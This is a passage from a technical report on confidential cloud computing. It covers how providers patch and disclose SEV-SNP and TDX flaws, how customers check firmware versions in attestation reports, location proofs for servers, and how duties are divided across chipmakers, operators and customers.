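The operator controls access to the building, installs the firmware and chooses the host's settings. Several defences described earlier depend on those settings: Ciphertext Hiding and SMT protection on AMD's servers, cryptographic integrity on Intel's, and error-correcting memory on some graphics cards. AMD's attestation report shows whether its two options are on. Customers may have to trust the operator about whether error correction is on for a graphics card's memory.

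Operators must also protect the ordinary software that CVMs run on. A CVM's data should stay secret even if an intruder takes over the hypervisor, but the intruder can then try the software attacks on AMD's chips. When another flaw appeared in KVM's handling of page tables in 2026, Google Cloud patched its hosts while they were running, monitored them for attempts to exploit it, and saw no evidence of active exploitation.

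Google Cloud published eight notices about confidential VMs between February 2024 and August 2026. In seven of them, it told customers that they didn't need to act, or needed to act only if Google had contacted them separately. The August 2026 notice covered flaws in Intel's TDX firmware that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers.

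Google seems to install fixes quickly. When Intel (2026) published a high-severity advisory on the TDX module on 10 February, Google announced the same day that its servers had the fixes. But "no action is required" means only that the customer doesn't have to install anything. A customer who bought a CVM to avoid relying on the host's word still has to check that the host installed the fixes. Only one of the eight notices, the one from February 2025, included the version numbers needed for that check.

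The eighth notice was about the faulty random-number instruction in AMD's Zen 5 processors. Google said that the 64-bit Linux kernel uses a safe version of the instruction, but that customers' own programs might not. Cloud operators can't check this for customers, because the programs run inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

Microsoft's Azure has a feature called secure key release, which gives a customer's key to a CVM only if the CVM's attestation satisfies a policy stored with the key. The customer is responsible for writing a strict policy. When the customer uses Microsoft's attestation and key services, Microsoft also runs the check, so a customer who distrusts Microsoft should verify the attestation independently and keep the key elsewhere.

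Amazon's AWS has a different design, called Nitro Enclaves. The customer splits off part of a rented virtual machine as an enclave, which has no permanent storage or outside network connection of its own. AWS's own hypervisor and hardware isolate the enclave, and AWS signs the attestation. This protects well against the customer's own administrators or an intruder in the rest of the virtual machine. A key stolen from an Intel server also cannot be used to forge AWS's signature. However, because AWS designs the isolation, runs the data center and signs the attestation, a customer who distrusts AWS has no independent chipmaker to rely on. AWS also offers SEV-SNP on some AMD servers, where AMD's signature gives the customer a second party to rely on.

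### The Fabricked patch from report to customer

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. The later dates come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) and Google Cloud's notice.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | ETH Zurich reports the flaw to AMD |
| 26 November 2025 | AMD releases platform firmware for Zen 5 servers |
| 2 December 2025 | AMD releases it for Zen 3 |
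| 15 December 2025 | AMD releases it for Zen 4 |
| 14 April 2026 | AMD publishes the flaw and the minimum TCB versions; Google Cloud announces that it has already protected its CVMs |

The server or motherboard maker builds AMD's firmware into a BIOS for each model, and the operator then installs the BIOS and restarts the machine. *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists a BIOS version for each motherboard for the Secure Processor flaw that AMD fixed despite its threat model. Thomas-Krenn tests BIOS versions before offering them for download, but customers who want a newer one sooner can get it from Asus or Supermicro. The notice dates from August 2026, eight months after AMD's first firmware for the flaw.

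Testing is sensible because a faulty BIOS can disable a server, but it also means a small operator may install a fix well after a large cloud company that works directly with AMD. When AMD disclosed the Fabricked flaw, it did not yet have a version number for the fix for embedded Zen 5 processors.

During the embargo, when the researchers and AMD kept the flaw secret, fixed firmware for Zen 5 existed for about four and a half months before AMD told the public which version to require. A customer could have demanded the newest version available without knowing about the flaw, but would have had to find out which versions the provider was running and accept some failed connections while the provider updated its servers.

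Tom's Hardware advised organisations to check with their cloud provider that it had installed the new firmware. This is a useful first step, but it relies on the provider's word, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the provider. The TCB version in the attestation report is better evidence of which firmware is running.

### What the version number catches

Suppose the law firm's AI service runs on two Zen 4 servers, only one of which has the Fabricked fix. Both run the same software, so their measurements match. Both reports also carry a valid AMD signature and show debugging as off. A client that checks only these things accepts both servers, but the host of the unpatched one could then turn on debugging and read the contract.

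The client can tell a patched server from an unpatched one by the firmware version in its report. AMD's minimum version for this fix on Zen 4 is 28, so a server that reports 27 fails the check. The host shouldn't be able to change 27 to 28, because AMD derives the signing key from the firmware version. On a server vulnerable to Fabricked, the host can forge the measurement, so a correct measurement is weak evidence unless the report also shows a recent firmware version.

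Customers cannot use one minimum for every machine, as AMD numbers each processor line separately:

| Server processors | Minimum SNP firmware version for the Fabricked fix |
|---|---|
| Zen 3 (EPYC 7003) | 29, plus a separate mitigation bit |
| Zen 4 (EPYC 8004 and 9004) | 28 |
| Zen 5 (EPYC 9005) | 5 |

The TCB version has several parts. Google Cloud's February 2025 notice about a flaw that, according to AMD, could let an attacker load malicious microcode gave minimums for the bootloader (4), the SNP firmware (24) and the microcode (219). A customer who set 24 as the minimum SNP firmware version for every server and never changed it would now accept Zen 3 and Zen 4 machines without the Fabricked fix, and reject a Zen 5 machine that had it.

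Even an up-to-date policy may not recognise every repaired machine immediately. AMD said that a new BIOS and a restart would enable attestation of the fix for the malicious-microcode flaw. An operator who loads new microcode into a running server may therefore protect a confidential virtual machine before the attestation report can confirm the fix.

Other fixes involve more than one update. To stop BadRAM, in which a memory module misreports its size, AMD required Zen 4 servers to have both platform firmware from August 2024 and SEV firmware from October. For StackWarp, which moves a program's stack pointer, AMD let operators choose between a microcode update and new platform firmware. AMD's bulletins have a column for the resulting attestation values. AMD (2026) used the same format in May for a large batch of flaws that included the one behind BreakFAST.

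### Making the check count

The version check does most good at the point where someone releases a key. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and give the key only to CVMs that meet the current minimum. When AMD publishes a new minimum, the owner would need to do roughly the following:

1. Look up the new values for every processor line that the service uses.
2. Check which versions the provider's machines report. Raising the minimum too early would lock the company out of its own service.
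3. Change the key-release policy, and the policy in the users' client program if that program checks attestation itself.
4. Restart the CVMs on repaired machines, so that each has to pass the new check before it gets the key.
5. Replace keys and passwords that vulnerable machines have held.

The last step is easy to forget, but it is necessary because raising the minimum does not protect secrets that a CVM has already received. A new key protects the next copy of the weights, but any weights that an attacker has already decrypted remain exposed.

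Keeping up with security advisories is also a lot of work. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories on over 200 flaws, according to Kovacs, and some fixes were pending or unavailable. Most of the flaws did not involve TEEs, but someone has to identify the ones that did. A small AI company may reasonably pay a specialist to maintain its minimum versions, but it would then rely on the specialist to keep them current.

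### Mior and Skyfall: fixes in stages

Server makers had AMD's main fix for Fabricked months before the public heard of the flaw. But the public learned of the November 2026 attacks, Mior and Skyfall, before some of the fixes were available. Mior sends the Secure Processor's writes to a graphics card, and Skyfall reads what a failed start leaves in the cache.

| | Mior | Skyfall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2026 | SEV firmware | Microcode |
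| November 2026 | Attack becomes public | Attack becomes public; platform firmware planned |
| December 2026 | Platform firmware planned | |
| Later | Fixes for embedded chips | Fixes for embedded chips |

These dates come from The Hacker News, which reported that AMD told customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker. Server makers therefore can't begin their work before AMD's planned firmware date, and most cloud customers will get the update after that.

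If the August updates close the holes by themselves, a customer can raise the minimum version it accepts as soon as the provider has installed them. If a server also needs the platform firmware, the customer has to wait for that too. For Mior, that would leave at least several weeks in which attackers could read about the method but customers couldn't demand the full fix. A company with very sensitive data could move it to an Intel server in the meantime, but it would then be relying on TDX's own security record.

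### When the customer has to patch

Customers had more to do under Google Cloud's notice on Turin, AMD's name for its fifth-generation EPYC processors. The notice covered three Transient Scheduler Attacks, the kind of flaw that Skyfall builds on. Google had protected its systems, but it couldn't stop leaks between programs inside a customer's virtual machine, because the customer runs the kernel there.

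According to The Hacker News, the notice affected five series of Google's machines. The work went in this order:

1. The maker of the guest's operating system releases a fixed kernel, and the customer installs it.
2. Google updates the information that a virtual machine gets about its processor. The fixed kernel uses this information to turn on its defence.
3. The customer stops the virtual machine completely and starts it again. Restarting only the operating system does not bring in the new information.

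Each step had a problem. When the notice appeared, Debian had a fix for the newest of the three flaws only in its unstable branch. Google did not explain how to tell when the processor information had reached a particular machine, so a customer could install a kernel, restart the virtual machine too early and wrongly believe the defence was on. Customers with older AMD processors had received the same stop-and-start instruction in July 2025.

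What customers had to do depended on the service. Those who rented a whole physical server, with no Google hypervisor, also had to patch their own hypervisor. Users of Cloud Run, where Google manages the machines, didn't have to do anything.

For an AI company, leaks between programs in one virtual machine matter most if users or agents can run their own code there. Patching a CVM's kernel changes the CVM's measurement if the kernel is part of the measured image. The company must publish the new measurement before the update, or its users' client programs will reject the patched service. It should later withdraw the old measurement, because otherwise the host could start the unpatched image and still pass attestation.

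### Proving where a machine is

The TCB version doesn't show whether someone has attached an interposer, but customers can try to verify that the machine is in a building where attaching one would be difficult. Chuang and colleagues found that several services adopted location checks after TEE.fail. They also suggest a stricter option, in which customers accept only specific processors they know are in secure places.

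The idea of using hardware to track where cloud work runs is older than TDX. Route Fifty (2013) reported on a proof of concept for this from the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The center wanted customers to be able to track their work because clouds move it freely among servers, while security laws differ from place to place. An expired IETF internet draft, *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, explains that the simpler method of checking an internet address is weak because anyone can disguise the address with a proxy or a VPN.

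The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of companies, keeps a public list of approved machines. According to zkVerify (2025), a member, the list links each machine's unique identifier to the facility where it runs. Several members must check and sign each entry, and the group can add entries but not change existing ones. A client reads the identifier in a machine's attestation report and looks it up in the list. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* mentions a planned browser extension that would show the result as a blue tick.

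Checking reports against the list of machines limits the damage from stolen keys. A forged report carries the identifier of the machine whose key the attacker stole, so the attacker needs a key from a machine on the list, not one extracted from a server at home.

But the identifier does not show that the listed machine produced the report. Someone who steals the machine's key before it enters the data centre, or an insider who steals it afterwards, can use any computer to forge a report with an approved identifier. Members who inspected the machine in March also can't know whether a technician fitted a board in April. The people who rely most on a blue tick may not see these limits.

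*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper that shares the alliance's name, proposes a stronger check called Data Center Execution Assurance. It relies on a TPM, a security component with its own signing key, which the data centre operator vouches for. The client checks that reports from the CVM and the TPM describe the same physical machine. An attacker who has stolen only the processor's key can't produce the matching TPM report. The design worked on TDX servers that Google Cloud rents out whole.

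Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining two roots of trust, the chipmaker and the data centre operator. It also mentions Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which is aimed specifically at physical attacks. Intel's advice that owners identify the platform certificates they hold is consistent with this approach.

For a customer whose main worry is the operator, these proofs bring back the trust that confidential computing was meant to remove. An operator can truthfully certify that a server is in its own data centre and then attach an interposer there. A government that can compel the operator can make it do the same. If several members sign an entry, trust in the list is spread among them, but each facility still has one owner.

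Other customers gain a good deal from the proofs. A blockchain network that used to accept anybody's server can now exclude machines in private homes. An AI company that trusts Google's guards but fears a hacker in Google's systems gets a guarantee that addresses that fear, because the hacker can't physically reach the memory slots. The operator also has less power than it would over an ordinary server. The customer trusts it to protect the hardware and tell the truth about its machines, but the TEE should still keep its administrators from reading the data through software.

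Chuang and colleagues state the remaining requirement on their poster: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." This is sound advice for current hardware, but it largely contradicts the claim that customers don't have to trust their cloud at all.

### What official bodies advise

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by performing computation in a hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE). This definition helps distinguish the technology from software-only products, but it doesn't specify which attackers the hardware must withstand. Customers need the chipmaker's threat model to find that out.

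European authorities have taken an interest partly because Europe depends on foreign clouds. SC Media says confidential computing is promoted for Europe's "sovereign cloud" plans, which would let European organisations keep control of their data in the cloud. Swiss NCSC's *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, says it is difficult to process data securely when the cloud provider manages both the software and the machines. Attoresi, in *Confidential computing*, written for the EU's data protection supervisor, starts from the risk that unauthorised people read or change data while a cloud service processes it.

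France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, acknowledges vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), but still credits the technology with "significant defence-in-depth". Used correctly, it may make attacks by the host or other customers harder, and it reduces the amount of software the customer has to trust. ANSSI also gives guidelines to cloud providers and security companies and describes the risks that remain for users.

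The agency dated its paper 1 October 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail became public, and nothing since then has made its judgement look too harsh. That judgement implies that a company should use confidential computing as extra protection with a provider it already has reason to trust. The lack of certifications also means that a hospital or law firm can't show its regulator a certificate and has to explain for itself which attackers its set-up stops.

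### Duties by attack

In this table, "customer" includes both the company that rents the CVM and the people who use its service. When the company must meet a duty through its software, users can only check that the company has published the code and that the measurement matches it.

| Attack | Chipmaker | Cloud operator | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer that reads memory (TEE.fail) | Treats it as out of scope; Intel can revoke a key once somebody reports the theft | Keep boards away from servers; prove which machines it owns | Accept only machines in known facilities; mask secrets in cryptographic code |
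| Interposer that changes memory (Battering RAM, DDRop) | AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM; Intel offers an integrity mode that stops part of the problem | Inspect memory slots; turn on cryptographic integrity | Ask which mode the host uses; choose an operator it trusts physically |
| Module that misreports its size (BadRAM) | Supply firmware that detects aliases | Install it; buy modules that lock their size data | Require a passed alias check in the report |
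| Misconfigured AMD chip (Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Mior) | Fix the firmware; publish minimum TCB versions | Install the BIOS and restart | Set a minimum for each processor line; replace exposed keys |
| Flaw in the processor core (StackWarp, Skyfall) | Supply microcode and publish the versions that prove it | Install it; turn off SMT until a StackWarp fix is in place | Raise the minimum version; patch the guest when told to |
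| Side channels in AI software (TDXRay, SparSEEty) | Gives developers guidance | Can do little, and may be the attacker | Use software whose memory access does not depend on the prompt |
| Diverted connection (attested TLS) | Can do little | Identify its machines truthfully | Check the server's name; tie the report to the connection's shared secret |
| Rowhammer on a graphics card (GPUBreach) | NVIDIA should make its driver check data from the GPU | Turn on error-correcting memory | Keep strangers' code out of the CVM |
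| Another customer who escapes a virtual machine | Keep the hypervisor out of protected memory | Patch and monitor the hypervisor | Use a CVM and check its attestation |
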